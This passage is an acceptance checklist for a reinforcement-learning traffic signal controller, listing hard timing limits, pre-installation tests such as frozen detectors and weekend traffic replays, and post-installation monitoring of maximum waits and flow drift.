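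### An acceptance list

Limits to enforce outside the learned policy:

- Fix the minimum green, yellow and all-red times, and block conflicting greens.
- Set a maximum wait for every movement, including pedestrian crossings, and check that the main road can still discharge its traffic.
- Serve every phase at regular intervals, even if its detector shows no one waiting.
- Switch to a fixed timing plan when a detector fails or the policy returns no decision.

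States to test before installation:

- Put one car on the side street during steady main-road traffic, add no others, and time its wait.
- Run every combination of the two queues from empty to full.
- Freeze each detector at empty and then at full, and repeat the tests with half the vehicles undetected.
- Block an exit, and stall a vehicle upstream of the sensors.
- Replay night, weekend and special-event traffic. Alsaqabi tested a controller trained on weekdays with weekend traffic, the largest regular change in the available data.

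Quantities to monitor afterwards:

- Record the longest wait for each movement. In the five-car example, side-street drivers make up about 2% of the traffic, so the 95th percentile for the whole junction stays below 24 seconds while one driver waits 400.
- Record the longest unbroken period of poor service on each approach. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) counts the time during which an approach's average wait stays above 60 seconds.
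- Count how many greens end at the maximum. A rising share may mean that queues no longer reach the threshold or that a detector has failed.
- Re-estimate the threshold from the log each month, using queue counts from a source other than the controller's own detectors.
- Compare current flows with the training flows using GEH, and repeat the tests when they diverge.
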